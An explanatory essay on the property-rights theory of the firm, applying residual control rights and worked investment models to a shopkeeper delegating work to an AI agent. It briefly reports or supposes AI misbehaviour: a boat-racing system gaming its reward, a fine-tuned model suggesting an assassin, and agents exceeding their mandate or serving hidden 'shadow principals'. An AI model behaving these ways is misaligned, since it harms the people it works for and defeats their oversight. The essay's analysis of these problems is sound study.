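# Residual control rights and the property-rights theory of the firm

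## Contracts with gaps and what owning something means

The property-rights theory of the firm tries to explain why people and companies own what they own, and why one company sometimes buys another instead of signing a contract with it. Contracts leave things out, and somebody has to decide the matters they don't mention. The theory defines ownership of an asset as the right to make those decisions. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the theory in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. Hart received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

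Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, introduce the idea with a publisher and a printer who have a contract for a certain number of copies of a book. The contract does not mention a second print run, but the publisher then learns something that would make one profitable. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether it goes ahead. A printer who owns the press can refuse, so the publisher has to offer money for the run, whereas a publisher who owned the press could order it. The extra copies will probably be printed either way, because both sides gain from a deal if the copies are worth more than they cost, but ownership affects how they split the gain.

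An agreement like this one, which does not cover every situation that may arise, is an incomplete contract. Specific rights are the rights over an asset that a contract spells out, such as the publisher's claim to the agreed number of copies. The decision about the second run falls under a residual control right, which is the right to decide how to use an asset in any matter that contract and law leave open. In this theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it.

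Such rights have limits. A company that has pledged a machine to a lender may need the lender's permission to sell it. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Hart, 1988) gives the example of a rented house. If a friend of the tenant moves in and hates the colour of the bedroom, the tenant can only try to persuade the landlord to repaint. If the paint starts to peel, the tenant can probably insist on repainting, because the law fills that gap in the lease.

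Hart argues that ownership matters because some of the rights it confers are too hard to describe in a contract, so the only way to transfer them is to transfer the asset. If people could write complete contracts, it would make no difference who owned what, because a contract could undo any right that ownership confers. For example, two separate companies could agree that one takes orders from the other, and two divisions of one company could agree that neither does.

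Everyday speech also uses "owner" for the person who collects the profit. But residual income, which is what remains of the earnings after fixed claims are paid, can go to one person while another has control. The chief executive of General Motors earns more when the company does well, but that does not make them a significant owner. Defining ownership by income would also make nearly every asset jointly owned, because parties so often share profits. Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, concludes that a company can get a share of another's verifiable profit by contract, and needs to buy the other company only if it wants control of the assets.

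The distinction gives a way to tell how integrated a business is. When shoemaking moved from workers' homes into factories, the workers might have earned the same rate per pair in both places. Grossman and Hart still count the factory as more integrated, because its owner owns more of the machines.

### Why firms exist, and the hold-up problem

By then, economists had been asking for half a century what a firm is. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) noticed that his colleagues described an economy in which prices direct resources, although a workman who moves from one department to another does so because he is told to. He asked why production needs bosses if prices coordinate it so well, and answered that using the market is costly. People have to find out what the prices are, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many such contracts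 with one, and it states only the limits of the employer's power. Coase also saw that the longer a contract is to run, the harder it is for the buyer to specify what the supplier should do, so the parties sign what would later be called an incomplete contract, which leaves the details for the buyer to settle later.

Coase then asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. He thought that organising one more transaction inside a firm becomes more expensive as the firm grows, and that an overstretched entrepreneur puts resources to worse uses. Grossman and Hart find this unconvincing, since the owner could always hire another manager.

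Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had raised a different difficulty in 1972. An employer can tell an employee what to do, but the usual penalty for refusing is dismissal, just as a customer can "dismiss" a grocer by shopping elsewhere. If the employer has no more power than the customer, authority does not distinguish a firm from a market.

Work in the 1970s concentrated on what happens after people commit to a partner. A relationship-specific investment is money or effort that is worth more inside one relationship than outside it, such as the money spent building a power station next to a particular coal mine. Someone who had plenty of competing partners to choose from before investing may have only one good one afterwards. Hold-up means using a partner's sunk investment to demand a larger share of the gains. *The holdup game* (2020) traces the word to 1934, when William du Pont described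 a threat by the Fisher brothers to leave General Motors together as "almost a hold up", and credits Victor Goldberg with reviving it in 1976.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, put numbers on the problem, again using a printing press. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 a day to run, so the owner breaks even on the $5,500 a day that a publisher has agreed to pay. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim hard times and push the price down almost to $3,500, because the owner could do no better elsewhere. That puts $2,000 a day at risk. Without a second customer, the owner's alternative would be to move the press, which would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day, and the amount at risk would be $3,000.

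A press owner can also hold up a newspaper that has no other press within reach, by suddenly reporting breakdowns or high maintenance costs. The threat of hold-up uses up resources as well as affecting who gets the money, because people try to protect themselves. They keep standby facilities and larger stocks, and they avoid specialised equipment that would lock them in. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. Book publishers are less vulnerable because a book can be printed later and by a press almost anywhere in the country.

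Their main historical case is General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. The exclusive deal protected Fisher's investment but left General Motors exposed. Demand for closed bodies soared, General Motors came to think the price was too high, and, by their account, Fisher refused to build plants next to the assembly lines. General Motors completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926.

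Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, reply that General Motors had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919 and that the two companies dealt with each other on trust. Klein and colleagues had noted the 60 percent stake in a footnote but argued that the Fisher brothers kept control despite it, so the dispute is partly about who had the residual control rights. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, concedes that all the new plants Fisher built in 1922–24 were next to General Motors assembly plants, but distinguishes the threat to refuse from the way a hold-up succeeds. The case illustrates well how hold-up could work, but it is rather weak evidence that it happened.

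### What a merger changes

Like Oliver Williamson, Klein and colleagues saw common ownership as a remedy for hold-up. They assumed that as assets become more specialised, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of owning. Grossman and Hart thought this failed to explain the main point, which is why a self-interested owner would behave any better after becoming a self-interested employee. A buyer that can audit a subsidiary could also have written audits into a contract with an independent supplier.

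If mergers do reduce opportunism, there should be no limit to them, and every buyer should absorb its suppliers. Grossman and Hart describe a merger that should never do harm. Company A buys company B and keeps B's former owner on as manager. A pays B the same price for its goods as before and gives the manager all of B's profit. Nothing seems to have got worse, and A can now step in when something goes wrong.

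Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls ten days in the summer of 1983 when he and Sanford Grossman tried to say how a firm differs from a contract. They first looked to authority, but a contract can also confer authority, for example by letting a buyer choose a quantity at prices agreed beforehand. They made progress once they stopped assuming that contracts were complete. In their account, a firm consists of the assets it owns, including machines, inventories, client lists and patents, but not its people, whom nobody can buy. A merger moves residual control rights from one party to another, without making contracts cheaper to write or giving anyone new information.

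In Hart's example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine. Their contract specifies the quantity, price and quality of the coal, but the parties could not list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract permits it, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. A plant owner who expects some dispute, even without foreseeing that it will be about ash, may instead build between several mines, although the coal then has to travel further. Buying the mine in advance removes the danger, because the plant's owner can then order the cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses to supply it.

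Asset ownership also distinguishes dismissing an employee from leaving a grocer. A customer who leaves a grocer loses access to the shop and its stock, whereas a power plant that owns a mine and dismisses its manager keeps the mine. An employee can therefore threaten to withhold only labour, while an independent supplier can threaten to withhold its assets as well. How much weaker the employee's threat is depends on how easily the employer can find a replacement. If nobody else could run the mine, the power plant would gain very little by buying it.

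The purchase also weakens the incentives of the mine's manager, because of the same transfer of rights. Suppose she thinks of a way to run the mine more efficiently. As the owner, she could have made the change and kept the benefit, but as an employee she needs permission from her boss, who can use the veto to take part of the gain. Expecting this, she puts less effort into having ideas. If the mine bought the power plant instead, the plant's manager would have the weaker incentives. Grossman and Hart conclude from a formal model that one party should own everything when its investment matters much more than the other's, and that the two should stay separate when both investments matter somewhat.

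The theory assumes that whoever owns an asset also runs it. Hart admits that this assumption fits partnerships and small companies much better than large corporations with scattered shareholders.

### Why an owner cannot promise to intervene only when it helps

A merger would do no harm if the new owner could promise to intervene in the subsidiary only when doing so would produce a net gain. Williamson called this selective intervention. If it were possible, one enormous firm could copy whatever small firms do and improve on some of it.

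Grossman and Hart's objection follows from the definition of residual rights. To make a binding promise, the owner would have to specify, in terms a court could apply, which interventions are allowed. But residual rights concern the matters that the parties could not describe in advance, and so could not write down as specific rights. The owner of the power plant may sincerely promise to approve every good idea from the mine, but the owner will still decide whether each idea is good and what the manager gets for it.

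Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at accounting. A manager who has been promised the division's profit depends on an owner who sets the accounting rules and the prices at which divisions sell to each other, and who can use both to shrink that profit. Even if the owner is honest, proving that nobody has manipulated the figures may be very expensive, so the manager will go on suspecting it and work less hard for the reward. Other divisions can also ask for a share of the gains from an innovation, and head office may find the request reasonable, whereas an independent supplier would refuse a customer who asked for the same. The manager also has less reason to look after the equipment, having given up ownership of it. Firms tend to respond with salaries and audits, which reduce these abuses but also some of the drive to innovate.

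Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, objects that most of Williamson's reasons show that merging is costly but reveal little about the cost of intervening itself. Foss adds that the comparison favours markets only on the assumption that courts generally enforce promises between companies. Where the rule of law is unstable, promises may be more reliable within firms than in markets. Reputation might also help, since an owner who hopes to buy other companies has reason to treat the first one decently. Grossman and Hart answer that reputation supports promises between separate companies too, so its effect on who should own what is unclear. That seems right, though it does not show that an owner's restraint can never be credible. It is fair to call selective intervention "impossible" in the sense that a court could not enforce the owner's promise of restraint, but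 the word is probably too strong because a manager might still reasonably believe that promise.

### Open-ended work for AI agents

Similar gaps appear when somebody gives open-ended work to an AI agent, a system that uses tools and accounts to pursue a goal over a series of actions, with little supervision of each step. An instruction to find new customers does not settle which messages the agent may send from the company's account or how much it may spend. Kolt (2026), who studies AI agents through the law and theory of agency, counts discretionary authority among the problems they raise and warns that incentives and monitoring might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Zhang (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, applies property rights directly, treating the certification of an agent as a conditional allocation of residual control. The property-rights theory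 fits AI agents imperfectly, because Grossman and Hart's argument depends on how people respond to incentives, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cautions that machine learning routinely leaves an agent's goals opaque, so its behaviour may depart from what economic theory predicts. The incentives of the people and companies around the agent are easier to analyse. Working out which of them should hold the residual rights begins with listing what the agent's instructions leave open and who might decide it. The next steps are to examine how ownership affects two parties' investment, what changes with several assets and parties, how cost trades off against quality, whether a better contract would do instead, and what evidence real industries provide. This groundwork is needed before saying much about accounts, credentials, budgets and computing power, how wide the agent's mandate should be,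 or what the theory leaves unsettled.

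## Listing what an agent's instructions leave open and who may decide it

The analyst starts by listing the assets an agent can access. For each asset, the analyst then lists the decisions that nobody has specified, because residual rights cover those decisions.

Suppose a shopkeeper sells kitchenware through an online marketplace and tells an AI agent to "raise profit". She gives it access to five assets: the shop's marketplace account, a payment card, the access keys that let software act in the shop's other systems, rented cloud computing power, and a list of past customers. She also limits its advertising spending to $500 a week and forbids it to sell anything below cost.

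The agent could use the card to buy a line of garden furniture, open a second storefront on the account, run paid work for strangers on the rented computers overnight, or offer the customer list to another retailer. Any of these might raise profit, and nothing the shopkeeper wrote forbids them.

### Where the gaps come from

She could write longer instructions, but how much that would help depends on why they have gaps. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts. People cannot foresee every event, describing all the events they can foresee would cost too much, and a court can enforce a term only if it can verify what happened.

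The shopkeeper may never have considered that a competitor might offer to buy the customer list. She knows that prices should change with the season, the stock and what other shops charge, but writing down the right price for every combination would take more time than the agent saves her. Her contract with the company that supplies the agent might forbid messages that put customers off. Both sides may see that customers are leaving, yet neither could prove to a judge that the messages were the reason.

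Longer instructions help mainly with the prices. For surprises like the competitor's offer, she can do little in advance except settle who will decide. Extra wording about the messages does little to help a judge, so it matters more who can stop the messages.

Tirole thinks economists rely too heavily on the idea that people cannot foresee events. Their models assume that people choose contracts and investments rationally, which requires them to know what payoffs to expect, even if they cannot say how those payoffs will come about. A firm that pays for research cannot describe an invention that does not exist yet, but it may have a good idea of what a successful one would be worth. The shopkeeper can use this kind of knowledge when she lists what her instructions leave open. She cannot foresee every purchase, but she knows roughly how much the agent could lose with a card that has a low credit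 limit. A leaked customer list could cost her far more, and she has no similar way to cap that loss.

Contracts that look complete also have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They add that people leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or because a judge will have better information later. The shopkeeper might reasonably do the same in the agent's first month, before she knows what it is good at.

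### An AI system's objective as an incomplete contract

The shopkeeper's instruction comes on top of an objective that designers have already built into the agent. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, who works on law and economics, argue that such objectives have gaps for the same reasons. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. Writing a perfect one would be like writing a contract that fixed a worker's pay for every action in all circumstances. Designers cannot think of everything, and further design work costs money. They also want some behaviour that no known training method can produce, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare to a contract term that no court could enforce.

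OpenAI, for example, rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The designers expected it to race, but it scored well by circling the targets without ever finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable, so they want designers to plan for an objective that will be wrong somewhere. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, on which most current agents run, and adds that complex human values are difficult to translate into a reward function.

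Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system can act against its designer's interests even though, unlike a worker with interests of her own, it gets its goal from the designer. The system pursues the goal the designer stated, which may not be the one the designer meant. Where the two differ, the system can do well by its own measure while leaving the designer worse off.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they have other ways to fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room, where a vase stands in the way. Neither the robot's reward function nor the worker's contract covers vases. The robot knocks the vase over, but the worker walks around it because she knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it,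 lose her job or feel ashamed.

A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not give the robot the worker's judgement. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, though those patients may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. The worker can usually predict what the people around her would condemn, and a lawyer or a court can help in doubtful cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building machines that can make similar predictions about whatever community they work in, instead of giving them one fixed set of values.

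The robot in this example now looks dated, because an agent built on a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and would probably avoid the vase. But the worker also has something to lose, and it is much less clear what an agent would have to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought outside penalties would be hard to apply to machines, and suggested a built-in loss, similar to guilt, for actions that people would judge wrong. Without something like this, the shop's agent might correctly predict that customers will resent a fifth reminder email and send it anyway, because its training put more weight on sales.

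Gillian Hadfield returned to the comparison in a paper with Andrew Koh. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes the many layers of training beneath an instruction. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a text. They then adjust it, for instance by rewarding answers that human evaluators would score highly or that fit a written set of principles. Filters and usually hidden instructions come on top of that. By the time the shopkeeper types "raise profit", other people have shaped how the agent will act on the phrase, and none of them can be sure what it is optimising.

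Training can also have unintended effects. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. In some other experiments, language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, but researchers have since disputed whether the models' preferences are stable. The shopkeeper should not assume that her agent is maximising profit just because she told it to.

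Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest one remedy taken directly from property-rights theory. If a worker's unspecified decisions matter more than the boss's, the best solution may be to sell the worker the firm. For an AI system, they take this to mean rewarding it for the wider results of its work. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also get credit for the size of the network and lose credit for bad publicity. "Raise profit" is a step in that direction, since it covers more than "sell more pans". But this remedy includes only the income side of ownership, since an agent can have the shop's profit as its goal while the shopkeeper keeps every right to overrule it.

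### The parties and the three questions

Besides the shopkeeper, who is the deployer, five parties have some control over the agent or its assets. The agent provider built the agent and runs it. The model developer trained the agent's underlying language model, and may be the same company as the agent provider. The marketplace is the platform, the cloud host rents out the computers, and the payment firm issued the card.

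Some of these parties may influence the agent without the shopkeeper noticing. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. For example, an agent provider that earned commission from a delivery company could build the agent to favour that company, and the shopkeeper would see only that her parcels were sent. Stocker and Lehr expect users with more skill and money to protect themselves better because they can customise their own systems, while a small shop is likely to use an agent as supplied.

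For each asset, the shopkeeper needs to ask who may decide on a use that nobody listed, who can exclude others from the asset, and who is able to act. Whoever may decide on unlisted uses holds the residual control right. Someone can exclude others through a court or by changing a password. Anyone with a working credential is able to act, with or without the right to use it. The owner of a printing press in a locked workshop would normally have all three powers, but different people can easily hold them over a digital asset.

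The table gives plausible answers for the shop, assuming the platform, the cloud host and the payment firm have all reserved the right to suspend their services.

| Asset | A use nobody listed | Who may decide | Who can exclude others | Who is able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace account | Opening a second storefront | The shopkeeper, within the platform's terms | The platform; the shopkeeper, by changing the password | The shopkeeper, the agent and the platform |
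| Payment card | Buying garden furniture to resell | The shopkeeper, within the card agreement | The payment firm; the shopkeeper, by cancelling the card | The shopkeeper and the agent |
| Access keys | Linking the shop's records to an outside service | The shopkeeper, within each service's terms | The shopkeeper and the services that issued the keys | Anyone with a copy, including the agent and perhaps its provider |
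| Rented computing power | Running paid work for strangers overnight | The shopkeeper, within the rental terms | The cloud host; the shopkeeper, by closing the agent's access | The shopkeeper, the agent and the cloud host |
| Customer list | Offering it to another retailer | The shopkeeper, within privacy law | The shopkeeper, until a copy gets out | Anyone with a copy |

In every row, the shopkeeper has the right to decide, but the agent is also able to act. Economists call effective control over decisions "real authority", and it matters when she chooses which credentials to give the agent. Her right to decide is worth less if she learns of a decision only afterwards, and how much less depends on the asset. She can cancel the card and perhaps return the furniture, but she has no sure way to get the customer list back from a retailer that has copied it.

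Her own rights are also limited. Tirole describes ownership as a bundle of decision rights, and notes that the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras included the rights to use an asset, sell it and receive the proceeds. The shopkeeper has only part of that bundle for the computers, which she can use but not sell. Her rights on the marketplace are even less certain, because she and the platform may disagree about whether she can let an agent into the account.

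### Whether an agent can own property or make a contract

The agent does not appear in the "who may decide" column because, in law, only legal persons can own property or make contracts. *Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod, 2010) defines a legal person as an individual, firm or government agency with the right to enter into binding agreements. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that US law does not recognise AI systems as persons with their own rights and duties, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to preserve that position. The Tennessee act became law in April 2026. According to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the word "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, a software program or any type of machine.

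Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar rules. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would prohibit AI systems from obtaining legal personhood. A 2026 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives also excludes AI from its definition of a person and defines the "owner" of an AI system as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" it. Under that definition, the model developer, the agent provider and the shopkeeper could all own the same agent. This breadth may help a court hold someone responsible for harm, but it would not settle which of the three may decide what the agent does next.

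An agent can still form a contract between other people. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a state enacts it. Its official guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. The Model Law builds on an earlier treaty, the Electronic Communications Convention, which already recognised contracts made by automated systems and was in force in 18 states when the commission adopted the Model Law.

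Suppose the shop's agent orders 4,000 frying pans overnight from a supplier whose own system accepts the order. Under Article 5 of the Model Law, the contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes the order to the person who used the system for that purpose, normally the shopkeeper, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Under the guide, courts should consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The order can be attributed to the shopkeeper even if she did not know about it or expect the result.

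Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the supplier cannot rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. This rule might apply to a supplier that had only ever sold her 40 pans at a time. Under Article 10, someone who breaks a legal rule generally cannot avoid the consequences solely by pointing out that an automated system did it.

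UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Attribution links the order to the shopkeeper, but other law determines what she owes, and she may have a claim against the agent provider if the agent was faulty. Businesses can also agree on their own arrangements. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard terms for this, though the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

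Outside contracts, it is harder to determine who is responsible for an agent's acts. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, generally holds a principal responsible only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. Few legal rules make people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent. An instruction as broad as "raise profit" makes both limits hard to apply, because it could cover almost any commercial act and the shopkeeper can foresee very few of them.

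Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to deal with this. The law could require somebody to register each agent and answer for everything it does, although that would go further than most existing liability rules. It could instead treat agents somewhat like corporations, which can sue and be sued in their own names. An agent would then need assets of its own that a court could seize. An article in AI Frontiers argues for keeping the second option open, because an agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might make it obey the law. It also warns that an agent could use property rights to build up wealth and power at people's expense.

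Grossman and Hart's theory gives little reason to make the agent an owner, at least for now, because nobody can reliably predict how ownership would change the agent's behavior.

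## Working out what ownership does to two parties' investment

An agent cannot own the assets it works with, so the rights over them must go to the people and companies around it. Either the shopkeeper or the agent provider could plausibly own many of these assets. Grossman and Hart compare possible owners by working out how much each party would invest in the relationship if it knew who would have the right to decide later.

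### The 1986 model step by step

Two companies, such as the power plant and the coal mine, deal with each other, and each has a manager who receives everything it earns. At date 0 the managers sign a contract that settles only who owns which assets and what one manager pays the other, because they cannot describe anything else that matters in terms a court could apply. Each then makes a relationship-specific investment. The plant's manager might adapt the boiler to this mine's coal, while the mine's manager works out how to dig it more cheaply. Each can see what the other has done, but neither could prove it to a judge.

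At date 1 the managers learn which of the many possible uses of the assets matter, for example which deposit the coal should come from. The owner of the asset has the right to choose, but the managers can now describe the choice precisely, so they can make a new deal about it. They agree on whatever is best for the two of them together and equally split the gain over their fallback payoffs, which are what each would get if bargaining failed.

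To see what this does to investment, start at date 1 and work backwards. Let q̂ be the uses the owners would choose without a deal, and q* the uses that are best for the two companies together. B₁ is the plant manager's benefit after subtracting the cost of the investment a₁, and B₂ and a₂ are the same for the mine's manager. The plant's manager ends up with the fallback payoff plus half the gain from the deal:

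$$B_1(a_1,\hat q)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[B_1(a_1,q^*)+B_2(a_2,q^*)-B_1(a_1,\hat q)-B_2(a_2,\hat q)\Big]$$

The manager picks the a₁ that makes this as large as possible, so its derivative with respect to a₁ must be zero. The mine's fallback does not depend on a₁. The best joint choice q* may shift a little as a₁ changes, but q* already maximises the total, so a small shift leaves the total unchanged. (This is the envelope theorem.) What remains is the first-order condition:

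$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_1(a_1,\hat q)}{\partial a_1}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_1(a_1,q^*)}{\partial a_1}=0$$

For the two companies together, the best investment would satisfy a simpler condition:

$$\frac{\partial B_1(a_1,q^*)}{\partial a_1}=0$$

The manager therefore gives half the weight to an investment's value under q̂, even though the two sides always reach a deal and q̂ never happens. Ownership affects investment because it determines q̂.

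Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit of work on the boiler is worth 10 if the plant burns the cleanest coal, 8 with medium coal and 2 with the dirtiest. Doing *a* units of work costs *a*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Medium coal is best for the two companies together, because the cleanest is very expensive to dig. The plant's manager should therefore do 8 units, since any more would cost more than they bring in.

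An independent mine would deliver the dirtiest coal if there were no deal, so the plant's manager values a unit of work at ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5 and stops at 5 units. If the plant owns the mine, its manager would order the cleanest coal if there were no deal, so the manager values a unit at ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9 and does 9 units, which is one too many. The plant burns medium coal either way, so the extra unit benefits the manager only by raising the price the manager can charge for agreeing to it.

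### Proposition 1, over-investment and under-investment

Investment would be right if the owners' choice without a deal were also the best choice. Proposition 1 in Grossman and Hart's paper covers cases where this is nearly true. If each manager's benefit depends mainly on how that manager's own company uses its assets, separate ownership gives almost the best possible result, and a merger in either direction generally does not. If the mine's manager hardly cares how either company uses its assets, the plant should own both, and vice versa.

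If one party is indifferent to a decision, taking it away from them does little harm to their investment, but leaving it with them could do a lot of harm to the other party's investment, because they may decide in ways that spoil the other party's plans.

Proposition 1 shows which owner is best, but not how much is lost by choosing another. The loss depends on whether the later decisions change the return on the investment. If work on the boiler saved the same amount whatever coal arrived, the mine's owner could still demand money for cleaner coal, but the plant's manager would do the right amount of work.

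Usually both managers care about the decisions, and every ownership arrangement distorts someone's investment. To compare the distortions, Grossman and Hart assume that an investment pays more when the later decisions suit the investor better, as the boiler work did with cleaner coal. A manager who owns everything can then count on decisions that suit them better than the joint optimum, and so over-invests, while the manager who owns nothing under-invests. With separate ownership, each manager controls only some of the decisions, and the result without a deal may be poor for both. Both are then likely to under-invest, though usually by less than a manager who owns nothing.

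This reasoning leads Grossman and Hart to conclude that one party should own everything when its investment matters much more than the other's. Because an owner may over-invest, however, giving one manager everything may not be ideal even if the other manager's investment is worthless. This problem disappears if the owner can replace the other manager and collect the benefit that manager would have received, since the owner then weighs both companies' returns. Grossman and Hart use the same reasoning to explain which insurance agents own their client lists.

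### A worked example: the shopkeeper and the agent provider

Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* presents a simpler version that draws on Oliver Hart's 1995 book. It adds the assumption that an extra unit of investment is always worth more if the parties work together than if they separate, whatever assets the investor owns. It also assumes that if they separate, the extra unit is worth at least as much to an investor with more assets. The return from separating has half the weight in each party's investment decision, so its lower value always pulls investment down and neither party over-invests. Each party expects to lose fifty cents of every dollar it adds to the joint gain, and recovers part of the lost incentive by improving its own fallback.

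Suppose the shop's agent works in a digital workspace that contains its saved instructions, software tools and links to suppliers' systems. Whoever owns the workspace decides on uses that the contract does not mention, including whether another company's agent may run in it. The shopkeeper invests x by learning how to brief the agent and catch its mistakes. The provider invests y by having its engineers learn the kitchenware trade. Both investments are in people's knowledge, so neither party can keep the other's if they separate.

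The investments cost x²/2 and y²/2, and together they yield 12x + 6y. If bargaining fails, a shopkeeper who owns the workspace can bring in another provider and earn 8x, while a provider who owns it can use it to serve another kitchenware shop and earn 4y. The party without the workspace gets nothing. All amounts are in hundreds of dollars.

If the shopkeeper is the owner, she gets her fallback plus half the gain from agreeing, less her costs:

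8x + ½(12x + 6y − 8x) − x²/2 = 10x + 3y − x²/2

Each unit of x brings her 10, so she invests 10. The provider gets half the gain, which is 2x + 3y, less its costs of y²/2, so it invests 3. The total net of costs is 12 × 10 + 6 × 3 − 50 − 4.5 = 83.5. The same steps give the other rows of the table. In the last row, each party can veto any use of the workspace, so both have a fallback of zero.

| Who owns the workspace | Shopkeeper invests | Provider invests | Shopkeeper's net payoff | Provider's net payoff | Net surplus |
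|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 12 | 6 | – | – | 90 |
| The shopkeeper | 10 | 3 | 59 | 24.5 | 83.5 |
| The provider | 6 | 5 | 23 | 48.5 | 71.5 |
| Both, each with a veto | 6 | 3 | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |

The shopkeeper should own the workspace, although the provider would prefer to own it, because ownership is worth 36 to the shopkeeper (59 − 23) and 24 to the provider (48.5 − 24.5). If the provider starts out as the owner, selling the workspace to the shopkeeper at any price between 24 and 36 leaves both better off.

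Shared ownership with vetoes produces the smallest surplus because it strengthens neither party's fallback. If the shopkeeper is the sole owner instead, her investment rises from 6 to 10 and the provider's stays at 3, which adds 16 to the surplus. If the provider is the sole owner, its investment rises from 3 to 5 and hers stays at 6, which adds only 4. Schmitz (2013), in *Bargaining position, bargaining power, and the property rights approach*, proves that in a model of this form joint ownership is never strictly better than sole ownership. His proof, too, concerns investments in what people know.

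If the two parties' numbers are swapped, so that the investments yield 6x + 12y and the fallbacks are 4x for the shopkeeper and 8y for the provider, it is now better for the provider to own the workspace. The surplus is 83.5 when the provider owns it and 71.5 when the shopkeeper does.

The best owner depends on how much ownership would change each party's investment, as well as how valuable that investment is, so the party with the more valuable investment should not always own the asset. Suppose the original figures hold, except that other providers' agents run badly in this workspace, so the shopkeeper's fallback is only x instead of 8x. As owner she would invest 6.5, barely more than the 6 she would invest without ownership, and the surplus would be about 70.4. The provider should now own the workspace, with a surplus of 71.5, even though a unit of her investment still yields twice as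 much as a unit of the provider's.

The fallback also has to grow with the investment. If the shopkeeper's fallback were to sell the workspace for a fixed 80, owning it would get her a better deal from the provider. But she would get the 80 however well she had learned to brief the agent, so she would invest 6, just as if she owned nothing.

Nobody running a shop will know these figures exactly, but it may be enough to judge which party would put in noticeably more work if it could take the asset elsewhere. Zhang similarly compares arrangements for controlling agents by their effect on investment.

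### What the result depends on

Ownership affects investment in the model only because the parties cannot contract on the investment itself. Hart points out that a contract might require the power plant to locate next to the mine, in return for a payment to make up for the later hold-up. But it may be impossible to specify that the plant must install a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently. Similarly, a contract could require the shopkeeper to attend ten hours of training but could hardly require her to pay attention.

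For ownership to affect investment, the parties must also be unable to settle the later decisions in advance. Grossman and Hart show that if the date-0 contract could fix the best use of each asset, both managers would invest the right amount regardless of who owned the assets. Each would keep the full return on their own investment because there would be nothing left to bargain over. The same would hold if a court could verify the managers' benefits, because a contract could then transfer one manager's benefit to the other and remove the conflict between them.

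Grossman and Hart assume that the managers know roughly what the later decisions will be worth. The managers don't need to know more than that, just as the firm can pay for research without being able to describe the invention.

Bargaining at date 1 costs nothing in the model, and both sides have the same information, so they always agree on the best use of the assets. All the waste therefore comes from investment. If bargaining is costly, or one side knows something the other does not, they may fail to agree, and the owner decides how the assets are used. In that case, who has control matters even if neither side invests.

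Moore thinks such failures are even more important in practice, and describes another Grossman and Hart model with no investments or renegotiation. The contract sets one price for trading and another for not trading. Suppose the two prices differ by 50. An order that costs the seller 60 to fill but is worth 80 to the buyer would benefit them jointly, yet an independent seller would refuse it. A buyer with control could force the order through, but could also force through one that costs 60 and is worth only 55.

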